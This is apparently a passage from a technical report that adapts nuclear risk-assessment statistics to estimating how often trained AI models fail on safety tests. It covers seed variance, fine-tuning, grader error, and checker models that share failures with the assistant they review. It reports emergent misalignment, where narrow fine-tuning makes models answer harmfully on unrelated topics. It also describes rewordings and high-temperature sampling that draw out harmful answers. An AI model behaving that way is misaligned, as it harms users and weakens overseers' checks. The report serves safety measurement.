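### Repeating a run from the same seed

The seed does not fully determine a training run, even in DataDecide, where it sets both the initial weights and the order of the training data. A developer therefore can't recreate a model by recording the seed alone, and an approver can't remove all the run-to-run variance by fixing the seed in advance.

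To test how much the seed matters, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the 1B models twice more from its original seed, confirmed that the initial weights matched exactly, and gave the new models the same safety training as the old one. Across the three runs, the failure patterns of models from different runs had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models from the same run. Repeating the seed therefore recovered less than a fifth of the extra agreement that comes from sharing a run. On harmless prompts, same-seed pairs agreed slightly less than pairs with different seeds.

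Repeated runs with the same seed can differ because graphics processors carry out many sums in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from one execution to the next, which changes the rounding. In a short experiment with three runs that started from identical weights, almost all of the 99 blocks of weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. By the end of full training, the distance between the first repeated run and the original was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. Chang and colleagues suspect that one part of the calculation causes the differences, but they did not isolate it.

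They also checked whether the change of equipment had lowered the agreement between runs, since DataDecide's models were trained on different machines. The two new runs, made on the same type of hardware and software, correlated at 0.851 with each other, and the first of them correlated at 0.839 with the original. The gap is small enough to be chance. In two further runs, they copied only the initial weights or only the data order from an existing run, and neither detectably increased agreement.

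Post-training, by contrast, gave nearly the same results when repeated. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base models and seeds, but divided the work among processors differently. The new models' failure patterns had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old ones after the noise correction, and their refusal rates moved by at most 2.2 percentage points on any set of prompts. Small numerical differences apparently have much less room to grow when training starts from a finished base model.

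The experiment covers one seed of one recipe, so the 0.844 may not be typical. But it does show that recording the seed isn't enough to reproduce a run. A developer who loses the weights and trains again from the same seed should treat the result as a new draw in the outer loop, because tests of the lost model are of little use in predicting where the new one will fail.

### Runs that share a base model

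Many companies fine-tune an existing model instead of pretraining their own. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples from the company's field. The base run is already fixed, so the outer loop samples only the fine-tuning run.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1B model and a 7B model on two harmless sets of instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, the 1B model trained on the same data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

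The nine-point gap overstates the effect of the seed. Each model answered 440 requests once each, so random variation in the answers can add a standard error of up to about 2 points to each score. The gap is also the widest among many comparisons. Fraser and colleagues found that scores differed even when they tested the same model repeatedly.

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change its score by several points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35B model from Alibaba to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question reasoning test. The models always gave their most likely answer and faced the same questions, so the gap came from training. The gap was larger than any effect they had found from changing the data or the training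 method in a single run.

Some of the gap arose because the models often left out the requested final line. It was missing from 10% of answers in the first run, 41% in the second and 3% in the third. If a missing line counts as a failure, φ varied more than tenfold between runs that differed only in their seed. Other behaviour hardly differed between the runs, and all three models almost always reasoned in Greek.

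Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the results look like an occasional failure, in which about one run in three comes out some 8 points low. Three runs can't establish that rate, because one bad run in three is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the standard deviation between runs at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, but the interval assumes a normal distribution, which occasional bad runs would violate. The possibility of such runs still matters when building an outer-loop distribution from a few runs, because a normal distribution can't represent them as a separate group.

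Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for it in 12 open models of up to 671B parameters, with two seeds each. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three with only one. One of the three was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose alignment score fell by 0.99 on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other.

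A significant result with one seed and not the other does not prove that the seeds differ, because the smaller effect may have only just missed the threshold. But a developer who fine-tuned one of those three models only once could easily have concluded that it was safe to fine-tune. All five affected models showed the larger effect with the same seed. That may be chance, which would produce such agreement about 1 time in 16, but if the seed gave every model its examples in the same order, the results are not independent.

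Models built from the same base run may also be less similar than expected if the developer makes even a small change before post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), Chang and colleagues split one pretraining run into branches that differed only in about the last 1% of their training text, then gave every branch identical post-training. They report that the branches refused similarly after the first stage of post-training but differently after further training. A developer who refreshes the end of pretraining for each release should therefore be cautious about treating the base run as fully shared.

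### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Developers now do much of their post-training by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This adds randomness, because the model generates its own training material by sampling. The evidence is mixed on whether the added randomness makes training runs differ more from one another.

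Some repeated training runs gave very similar results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three seeds for each of several coding experiments. The share of problems that models solved at the first attempt had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points at 7B parameters and at most about 0.5 at 32B. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 points in the average scores of three near-identical runs that started from an 8B model. Repeating every test on one of those models suggested that most of the variation on individual tests came from the testing itself, so the real differences between the runs may be even smaller.

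Other results vary much more between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how strongly a model's behaviour depends on the reasoning it gives, under two reward schemes with three seeds each. Under one scheme, the three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign of the effect depended on the seed. The runs differed from each other by more than the two schemes did. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, does not accept a single run as evidence of a two-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning or of a method's stability.

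The disagreement probably comes partly from what people measured. The steady results are average scores on the skill that the reward targets, which training pushes every run to improve. The unstable result concerns a side effect of training. Many safety failures are also side effects, so a small τ estimated from coding accuracy may underestimate the τ for harmful behaviour.

The coding results are also weak evidence that larger models generally vary less. The 35B fine-tune varied a great deal, and the two models with consistent emergent misalignment were both above 200B. More importantly, none of these experiments on larger models repeated pretraining, so they leave out variation between pretraining runs, which was the larger part of τ in the 1B study under both graders.

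Some researchers have pretrained the same language model several times, but they did not test refusals. Van der Wal and colleagues list 25 versions of BERT, ten runs of GPT-2 and ten 7-billion-parameter models with the design of Meta's Llama 2. Each of the 7-billion-parameter runs took about 15,000 hours of processor time. None of these models was trained to refuse.

### From common failures to rare ones

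The 1B study measured failures that happen in tens of per cent of answers. Many of the failures that worry developers and regulators are far rarer, perhaps one use in a million, and there is no safe way to scale the results down to such rates. A τ of 3.44 points can't apply to a φ of 0.0001%. Scaling τ in proportion to φ looks more reasonable. On the grader's scale, the run-to-run standard deviation is about 6.5% of the average failure rate, so with a normal distribution the 95th percentile would be only 1.24 times the 5th. The corresponding ratio for the diesel generators was 3.0, so taken at face value, training runs would be much more alike than power plants.

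But the relative spread is small because the failure rate is averaged over thousands of prompts, about half of which produce failures by the grader's count. Differences between runs on individual prompts largely cancel out. A rare failure may depend on only a few inputs, so there is less canceling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one use in 1,000 contains a certain unusual request and that models fail only on that request. If one training run produces a model that fails on 90% of those requests and another produces a model that fails on 20%, their failure frequencies are 0.09% and 0.02%, a ratio of 4.5.

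The measurements show the same tendency on a smaller scale. In the 1B study, the order of two types of attack reversed between runs of one recipe in about a quarter of cases, even when one type led by 10 to 20 points. Between models from the same run, the order reversed only 2.2% of the time, so sampling noise was not the cause. In the Greek study, changing the seed moved the average score by less than 8 points, but it cut the share of true statements that one model classified as true from 84.7% to 17.3%.

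The effect of model size is also uncertain. Chang and colleagues repeated part of their work on smaller models and again found that failure patterns followed the pretraining run. Failures correlated more between models that shared a run than between models that shared only a recipe, by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three sizes from one model family, all far smaller than the systems that large developers release, are too few to show whether the gap keeps shrinking as models grow.

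## Fitting the outer-loop distribution and updating it with tests

After measuring failure rates on a few training runs, an analyst must fit a distribution from which the outer loop can draw φ. This means choosing its shape and estimating its spread, and a few runs are not enough to determine either. The analyst can then update the distribution with tests of the released model, though these help much more with common failures than with rare ones.

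### Choosing a shape

For component failure data, nuclear analysts typically use beta, gamma or lognormal distributions, according to the NRC's lecture on uncertainty. The gamma suits failures per hour of operation. For φ, which is a share of uses, the main candidates are:

- **Beta.** The density is proportional to φᵃ⁻¹(1−φ)ᵇ⁻¹, and the mean is a/(a+b).
- **Logit-normal.** The quantity ln(φ/(1−φ)), called the logit of φ, follows a normal distribution.
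- **Lognormal.** The logarithm of φ follows a normal distribution. This allows values above 1, which are impossible for a share, but for rare failures it is almost the same as the logit-normal.

The candidate distributions differ mostly in the upper tail, which describes unusually bad models. The table compares a beta and a lognormal distribution that both have a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.1% (invented figures). A logit-normal would give nearly the same results as the lognormal.

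| | Beta | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 95th percentile | 0.30% | 0.28% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.69% | 0.93% |
| Chance that φ exceeds 1% | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

The choice of distribution hardly matters up to the 95th percentile. Beyond that, a model with ten times the average failure rate is about 16 times as likely under the lognormal as under the other distribution. No realistic number of training runs could show which tail is right, so the analyst should try both distributions and see whether the decision changes.

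The choice of distribution matters more when the spread is wide. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, fitted gamma and lognormal distributions to two sets of nuclear data. For losses of off-site power, where the 23 sources differed little, the means were 0.09 and 0.10 events a year. For digital control equipment, whose failure rates varied enormously, the gamma had a mean of 0.09 and the lognormal a mean of 1.1, although their medians (0.011 and 0.007) and 95th percentiles (0.43 and 0.55) were fairly close. A small probability of huge failure rates largely determined the lognormal mean, which was twice that distribution's 95th percentile. The gamma could fit such a wide spread only by concentrating probability near zero, which Kelly and Atwood think made its mean too low. The beta behaves the same way when a is far below 1.

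Kelly and Atwood suggest that the median may represent such data better than the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical model, but an operator who wants the expected number of failures needs the mean, even though it depends on the assumed tail.

None of these distributions has room for a separate group of bad runs, which the Greek fine-tuning results hinted at. A mixture does:

p(φ) = (1−h) p_good(φ) + h p_bad(φ)

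Here h is the share of runs that go wrong. The outer loop draws h and the type of run as before, then draws φ from the matching curve.

### How little a few runs reveal

Suppose that the logits of φ follow a normal distribution across runs, and that k runs give an average logit x̄ and an estimated standard deviation s. The true standard deviation σ then has a 95% interval from

s√((k−1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s√((k−1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

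where the χ² terms are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom. The last column of the table below shows how far above x̄ the analyst should put the 95th percentile for the next run, after allowing for the uncertainty in both the average and the spread. If both were known exactly, the figure would be 1.64.

| Runs | 95% interval for σ | 95th percentile for the next run |
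|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | x̄ + 3.37s |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | x̄ + 2.34s |
| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | x̄ + 1.92s |

Say that three runs have a typical failure rate of 0.1% and that s is 0.5 (invented figures). Treating s as exact puts the 95th percentile for the next model at 0.23%. Allowing for the uncertainty puts it at 0.54%. The difference comes entirely from not knowing the run-to-run distribution, so the outer loop has to draw that distribution as well as the run:

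```
for j = 1 to m:                          # one outer pass
    draw u from chi-squared with k-1 degrees of freedom
    σ_j = s * sqrt((k-1) / u)            # spread between runs
    draw μ_j from Normal(x̄, σ_j² / k)    # average for the method
    draw x_j from Normal(μ_j, σ_j²)      # this training run
    φ_j = 1 / (1 + exp(-x_j))
```

The second argument of each Normal is the variance. The program is equivalent to starting with no opinion about the average or the spread, which is too agnostic when there are only three runs. In the example, it gives a probability of about 0.35% that the next model fails in more than half of its uses. That possibility adds at least 0.17 percentage points to the predictive probability, which is more than the typical failure rate. Almost nobody would think such a bad model that likely after the method had just produced three models with failure rates near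 0.1%.

The remedy is a prior distribution for σ that gives little weight to absurd values but is not too tight. An earlier analysis of the digital equipment data used those same data to bound σ between 1 and 3.5, and got a mean failure rate of 0.29. Kelly and Atwood found that these bounds had cut off the upper tail of σ. Widening them to between 0 and 5, along with using a less restrictive prior for the other parameter, raised the mean to 1.1. They advise against setting the bounds from the data under study, and recommend checking that the fitted distribution of σ does not run into its upper limit. For reference, a σ of 1.4 on the logarithmic scale puts a factor of 100 between the 5th and 95th percentiles of φ.

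Testing each model more can't replace testing more models. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, reviewed the statistics behind a German database of nuclear plant failures. They point out that observing the plants for longer eventually gives each plant's failure rate exactly, but does not add plants. With only about ten plants, the data never outweigh the prior on the population's parameters. Likewise, a developer who tests three models on a million prompts each will know their failure rates very accurately, but will have only three rates from which to estimate the distribution across models.

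Comparing two training methods takes even more runs. Given their estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each method to reliably detect a 6.3-point difference in accuracy, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point difference, both more than they could do.

### Substitutes when a large model is trained once

Most developers of large models will have only one complete run. They can get a value for σ from elsewhere, but applying it to their own model always requires an assumption.

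**Repeating only post-training** assumes that pretraining adds little to the spread, or adds a known proportion. In the 1B study by Chang and colleagues, post-training seeds alone would have captured about 61% of the full run-to-run standard deviation for harmful requests and about 43% for wrongly refused harmless ones. If the same proportions held for a larger model, the analyst would multiply the measured spread by about 1.6 for harmful requests and 2.3 for harmless ones. Repeating post-training is also a poor way to predict which attacks would work on another pretraining run. The most successful of 91 attack templates stayed the most successful in 67% of comparisons after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. These limits don't apply to future releases built on the same base run, because they share the same pretraining.

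**Repeating small models** assumes that the relative spread is the same at the target's size. Failure rates usually change with size, so it is better to carry over σ on the logit scale than a spread in percentage points, but nobody has shown that σ stays constant across sizes. To get the target's σ, the analyst can multiply the small models' σ by a correction factor drawn in the outer loop. A 90% range from one third to three for this factor would allow the target's σ to be smaller or larger than the small models' σ. This range is a judgement, so readers should be able to see it and change it.

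**Borrowing from related models** means fitting a hierarchical model, which treats the spreads of several model families as draws from a common distribution. For family g,

ln σ_g ~ Normal(m, ω²)

The data from all the families determine m, the typical log-spread, and ω, how much spreads differ between families. The target's σ is then one more draw from the same distribution. This assumes that, before seeing the target's results, the analyst has no reason to expect it to be more or less variable than the others. It also assumes that the families are independent once m and ω are known, which is doubtful if they share data or training code. The published experiments suggest that ω is not small, since scores varied at least four times as much between the Greek runs as between the repeated coding runs. However, all of these experiments measured accuracy rather than harmful behaviour.

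**Expert judgement** assumes that the experts have seen enough comparable runs to know how much they vary, and that they are not overconfident. Few people have seen repeated pretraining of a large model, so the assumption is weak for exactly the case in which the analyst most needs it. Questions about observable results are probably easier to answer than questions about σ. An expert might say that, if the developer trained the model many times, the 95th percentile of the failure rates would be R times the 5th. Then

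σ ≈ ln R / 3.29

so R = 10 gives σ = 0.70. If experts disagree, the outer loop can pick one expert's value at random in each pass, which preserves the disagreement. Averaging their answers into a single σ would hide it.

A developer can combine these substitutes. It might measure the post-training spread on the large model, use small models to estimate how much pretraining adds, and ask experts only for the range of the correction factor. The experts then have a narrower question to answer, and the estimate uses data from the real system where such data exist.

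### Two-stage Bayes

Nuclear analysts met a similar problem when they wanted the failure rate of one plant but had more data on other plants. Kaplan and Garrick describe the case of an analyst who wants to know how often the turbine at a particular plant will trip, meaning shut down suddenly. The analyst has three kinds of information, each with a counterpart for AI:

| | Nuclear plant | AI system |
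|---|---|---|
| General background | Design of the turbine and operating procedures | Knowledge of the training method |
| Similar cases | Trips at similar plants | Test failures of other training runs |
| The case in question | Trips at this plant | Test failures of the released model |

Bayes' theorem brings these kinds of evidence together by multiplying a prior distribution for φ by the likelihood, the probability of the observed evidence given each possible φ, and rescaling the result to integrate to 1. In the simpler version, the analyst combines the background and the record of similar plants into one generic prior, then updates it with the plant's own record. *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies* (Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues, 1980) uses this approach, with generic distributions from the literature.

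The two-stage version uses the theorem twice. The first stage starts from the background alone and updates it with the records of the other plants. This gives a population variability curve, which is the distribution of failure frequencies across plants. The second stage uses that curve as the prior and updates it with the record of the plant in question. Kaplan and Garrick left the details for later, and Kaplan worked through examples in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (1983).

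For AI, let η stand for the parameters of the run-to-run distribution, such as a and b for a beta. Suppose that run i fails xᵢ of nᵢ tests. The first stage is

p(η | other runs) ∝ p(η) ∏ᵢ ∫ P(xᵢ | φ) p(φ | η) dφ

where P(xᵢ | φ) is the binomial probability of xᵢ failures in nᵢ tests. Averaging p(φ | η) over this result gives the population curve. The integral also keeps test noise from passing as a difference between runs. If several identical models each fail in 0.1% of uses, and each takes 10,000 tests, one may easily fail 4 times and another 17. An analyst who calculated σ directly from those shares would find a large spread where there was none.

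In the second stage, the released model fails x of n tests, and

p(φ | all tests) ∝ φˣ(1−φ)ⁿ⁻ˣ p(φ)

With a beta prior the answer is simple. Beta(a, b) becomes

Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

with mean (a+x)/(a+b+n). The prior therefore counts as a earlier failures in a+b earlier tests. A Beta(1, 999) prior has a mean of 0.1%, and if the released model then fails 6 of 2,000 tests, the updated mean is 7/3,000, or 0.23%. The observed share was 0.30%, and the prior pulls the estimate part of the way back towards 0.1%.

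The first stage leaves a and b uncertain, so the program holds many possible pairs. It has to weight each pair by how well it predicted the test result, using the beta-binomial formula

P(x failures in n tests | a, b) = C(n,x) B(a+x, b+n−x) / B(a,b)

where B is the beta function. It then draws φ from the updated beta for each pair. The same formula replaces the integral in the first stage.

Logit-normal, lognormal and mixture distributions have no such shortcut, but importance reweighting works for any shape. The program draws many values φⱼ from the population curve, gives each a weight

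wⱼ ∝ φⱼˣ(1−φⱼ)ⁿ⁻ˣ

and uses the weighted draws as the updated distribution. If the tests are very informative, nearly all the weight may fall on a handful of draws. A common check is the effective number of draws, (Σwⱼ)²/Σwⱼ². If it is small, the program needs more draws or a better starting distribution.

Two-stage models can give unstable results when there are few runs. Bunea and colleagues applied a gamma model to records from three plants with one failure in total, and compared the results with those from the German database's own software. The 95th percentiles were close, but the 5th percentiles differed by more than a factor of three. The two programs had cut off the parameter ranges at different points, and the gamma model's likelihood has a long ridge instead of a peak, so many pairs of parameters fit about equally well. In earlier work, different cut-offs had changed the median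 and the 95th percentile by as much as a factor of five. The lognormal likelihood did have a peak, so the cut-offs mattered much less.

Bunea and colleagues also criticise a shortcut called empirical Bayes, which estimates the population curve directly from the observed failure rates and then treats it as known. If the plant being assessed is among those used for the curve, its record counts twice. A developer should therefore leave out the released model's tests when estimating the curve. The version they reviewed can't be used when no plant has had any failures, and the equivalent case, where no model has had any, will be common for rare AI failures.

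### When tests outweigh the prior

For a beta prior, the prior mean has a weight of (a+b)/(a+b+n) in the updated mean, so the tests count for more than the prior once n exceeds a+b. If the run-to-run standard deviation is half the mean, that happens after about 35 tests when the average failure rate is 10%, about 4,000 when it is 0.1%, and about 4 million when it is one in a million. In general, for rare failures, the tests take over once the expected number of failures in them exceeds roughly

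1/(relative spread)²

where the relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A developer who expects runs to differ greatly should therefore give way to the test results sooner than one who expects them to be much alike.

When failures are common, the number of training runs and the choice of distribution usually matter little once the released model has been tested. If a model fails 10% of the time, a few thousand tests will lead to almost the same estimate whether the analyst started with three training runs or thirty, and whether they fitted a beta or a logit-normal. For such failures, most of the effort should go into testing the released model.

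When failures are rare, passing thousands of tests may barely change the estimate. With the prior that has a mean of one in a million and a standard deviation half as large, 10,000 tests without a failure lower the mean by only a quarter of one per cent. The tests alone could not support a figure as low as the prior's, since they put a 95% upper limit on φ of about 0.03%, or 300 in a million. Readers should be told that nearly all the confidence that failures are as rare as one in a million comes from the run-to-run distribution.

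Clean tests still remove the worst possibilities. A model that failed in 0.1% of uses would pass 10,000 tests only about once in 22,000 attempts. A few hundred clean tests might eliminate the bad group in a mixture, and about twenty would eliminate the remote possibility, in the three-run example, that the model fails in more than half of its uses. But a model that fails once in 100,000 uses, ten times worse than expected, would pass all 10,000 tests about 90% of the time. The tests help least with failure rates between one in a million and one in ten thousand, where the assumed tail and the substitute for retraining determine the answer.

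### Adding the mix of uses and grader error

The released model's tests rarely contain requests in the same proportions as real use. The analyst can divide uses into categories and write

φ = Σ π_c φ_c

where π_c is the share of uses in category c and φ_c is the failure rate there. Tests update each φ_c. The shares come from usage records or, before release, from judgement, and the outer loop can draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the beta to several shares that must add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model fails in 1% of medical uses and 0.01% of the rest. If 2% of uses are medical, φ is about 0.03%, and if 10% are medical, it is about 0.11%. More tests would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about the users.

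The program should draw all of a model's category rates together, because they come from the same training run. If it drew each category's rate from a different run, low rates in some categories would offset high rates in others more often than they really do.

To account for grader error, the analyst draws the grader's catch rate c and false-alarm rate w from distributions based on hand-checked answers. The share of answers that the grader marks as failures is then cφ + w(1−φ), which replaces φ in the importance weights. The program has to reweight φ, c and w together because a high count of marked failures could come from a high failure rate or a high false-alarm rate. After the update, draws with a high φ will tend to have a low w.

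Grader error can easily be the largest part of the uncertainty. Chang and colleagues collected more than nine million answers to adversarial prompts, so chance variation in the average failure rate was negligible. But after they used about 400 hand labels to correct for grader error, their estimate of the average still ranged from 23.0% to 32.4%.

False alarms cause even more trouble when failures are rare. Suppose that a model fails in 0.01% of uses and its grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers (invented figures). About ten of every eleven flags are then false, and a modest error in the false-alarm rate w could be as large as the whole failure rate. Having people check every flagged answer mostly solves this, but it doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. The analyst still has to divide the confirmed failure rate by c, the uncertain share of failures that the grader catches.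 Estimating c requires known failures, perhaps ones that the developer plants in the test set, and these may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

### One draw for every copy of a model

Many copies of a released model run at once, and developers build other products on it. These copies and products all share one training run, so they should share one draw of φ. A program that draws φ separately for each of 1,000 copies would understate the relative uncertainty about total failures by a factor of about 32, because running more copies does not reduce that uncertainty.

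When two components must both fail, separate draws also give the wrong average, as they would for the two backup generators. Apostolakis and Kaplan drew attention to this mistake in 1981, and risk analysts now call the link between the components a state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose that an assistant and the checker that reviews its work are copies of one model, and that their failures are independent once φ is known. Like the generators, they fail together with frequency φ². Since the variance of φ is E[φ²] − (E[φ])²,

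E[φ²] = mean² + variance

If φ has a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.2% (invented figures), the squared mean is one in a million and the variance is four in a million. The pair therefore fails together in five uses per million, the sum of the two, which is five times what separate draws of φ would give. The components do not influence each other in this calculation, and the extra risk would disappear if the analyst knew φ exactly.

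The error grows quickly with the number of components. For three copies, the probability that all three fail is about 45 times the cube of the mean under a beta distribution and 125 times under a lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation. Most of that probability comes from the unusually bad models in the upper tail, so a safety case that relies on several layers of the same model depends heavily on the assumed shape.

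A developer could instead take the checker from a separate training run by the same method. The program would then draw the method's average failure frequency μ once and the two runs separately. If the two runs' failure frequencies are φ₁ and φ₂,

E[φ₁φ₂] = (E[μ])² + Var(μ)

The run-to-run variance τ² no longer appears, so the second run helps most when runs differ a lot and the method is well understood. But if the assistant and the checker handle the same request, they will still tend to fail together on hard requests, like the programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The inner loop therefore has to give both components the same input.

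## Building the inner loop from inputs and sampled outputs

For a given training run, the inner loop estimates how often the resulting model fails. Let q_r(x) be the probability that the model from run r fails on input x when it samples an answer. The run's failure frequency is the average of these probabilities over Q, the pattern of use:

φ_r = ∫ q_r(x) dQ

This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula for one program, with a probability in place of their 0 or 1. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls q_r(x) the elicitation probability.

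Two models with the same φ_r can fail in different ways. One might fail every time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, while the other fails 1% of the time on every input. A test with one answer per input can't distinguish them, but the difference determines how to look for rare failures and whether failures in real use will come in clusters.

### One pass through the inner loop

With the model held fixed, the program does the following:

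```
for i = 1 to n:                          # inputs
    draw an input x_i from the pattern of use
    for l = 1 to k:                      # answers to that input
        sample an answer at the deployed settings
        grade it and record failure or success
    q_i = failures / k                   # estimates q_r(x_i)
φ_r is estimated by the average of q_1, ..., q_n
```

This program needs a real model to test. Training runs that nobody has carried out have no weights, so the outer loop draws φ_r from the fitted run-to-run distribution and the inner loop only simulates whether each use fails.

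The deployed settings include the developer's standing instructions, any filter that can block an answer, and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Testers often use greedy decoding, which switches the randomness off and takes the model's most likely word at every step. That replaces q_r(x) with a 0 or a 1. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much risk testers can miss this way. They put 313 plainly harmful questions to five small open models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1.

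| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is not a failure frequency, because a question that draws one harmful answer in 10,000 counts fully there but adds almost nothing to φ_r. The column is also very sensitive to errors by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of questions even if no answer were harmful. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that false alarms are not the main cause of the other models' higher figures, unless the judge errs more often on their answers.

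### When one event is a whole task

An agent is a model that does a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. For an agent, one event is a whole task, and φ_r is the share of tasks in which something goes wrong. The inner loop draws a task and the starting state of the files or websites involved. It then runs the model, returning the results of its actions until the model stops, and grades the complete record. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counts the surrounding software, including its instructions, tools and control loop, as part of the prompt. A developer should therefore test the agent in the same software that customers will use.

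It is tempting to test single steps and multiply. If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, a task of T steps goes wrong with probability

1 − (1−p)ᵀ

which is 4.9% for p = 0.1% and T = 50. But the steps of a task share a history. One early misunderstanding can spoil twenty later steps, in which case the formula overstates the share of bad tasks, and a test of isolated steps may miss errors that only appear after a long exchange. When the task includes a conversation, the program also has to simulate the user. Angell and colleagues propose a second model for that role. Any consistent difference between the simulated user and real ones belongs in the outer loop, like the grader's bias.

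### Why more answers per input soon stop helping

If the analyst draws n inputs and samples k answers to each, the variance of the estimated failure frequency is

σ²_input/n + σ²_output/(nk)

Here σ²_input is the variance of q_r(x) across inputs, and σ²_output is the average of q_r(x)(1−q_r(x)), which measures how much answers to the same input vary. The two add up to φ_r(1−φ_r).

Suppose a model fails half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the rest. Then φ_r is 1%, σ²_input is 0.0049 and σ²_output is 0.0050.

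| Inputs | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error of φ_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.31 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.23 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.22 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.10 points |

A sample of 1,000 inputs contains about 20 troublesome ones, give or take four or five. Sampling more answers to the same inputs does not reduce that variation, so a million answers spread over 1,000 inputs give a worse estimate than one answer to each of 10,000 inputs. For a fixed total number of answers, one per input is never worse than any other split. Repeated answers are useful when new inputs are expensive, for example because a specialist has to write each one, or when the analyst wants to know q_r(x).

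### Measured splits between inputs, wording and sampling

Messing compared inputs with repeats on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Differences between questions on the same subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance in the estimated average score, while all the terms involving the prompt's wording together accounted for 2.7%. On a fixed budget, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added new questions until they ran out and then varied the wording. If repeats added no information, they would multiply the error by √3, or about 1.7, so these repeats added almost none.

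*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of wording. The researchers altered the questions in popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers, by paraphrasing them or adding typos, stray spaces or irrelevant context. For most open-weight models, about half the variance in whether an answer was correct came from these changes and the rest from differences between the questions. For two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the changes accounted for more than about a quarter of the variance. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figure for wording includes any randomness in the answers, and they describe it as an upper bound.

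These results conflict less than they seem to, because Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers, while Messing splits the variance of an average over many questions. If typos turn one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, two answers change but the average doesn't. Some losses aren't offset by gains, though. The most harmful word-level change, usually something like typos, lowered each model's score by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points across six benchmarks.

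In the inner loop, the input includes the user's wording, which varies from person to person. A test set with one tidy phrasing of each request omits this variation, which can have an enormous effect on refusals. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For a question asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. Choosing the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but a developer who tested only the original would have had no warning of the higher risk.

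Evidence on output sampling alone is thinner. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 answers to each. Repeated sampling accounted for 10.56% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 33.70% of the variance in their number. The total variance includes differences between models, which an inner loop with fixed weights doesn't have. Excluding those differences raises the shares to about 18% and 69%. The task invites variety, so neither figure should be used in a model of safety failures, but they show that sampling's share of the variance can depend heavily on the quantity measured, even for the same answers.

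In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, repeated judgements of the same stored answers contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average. This figure does not measure how much a model's answers vary when it is sampled repeatedly. About 73% of the variance came from terms involving the choice of judge model, which is a reason to keep grader error in the outer loop.

### Matching the inputs to real use

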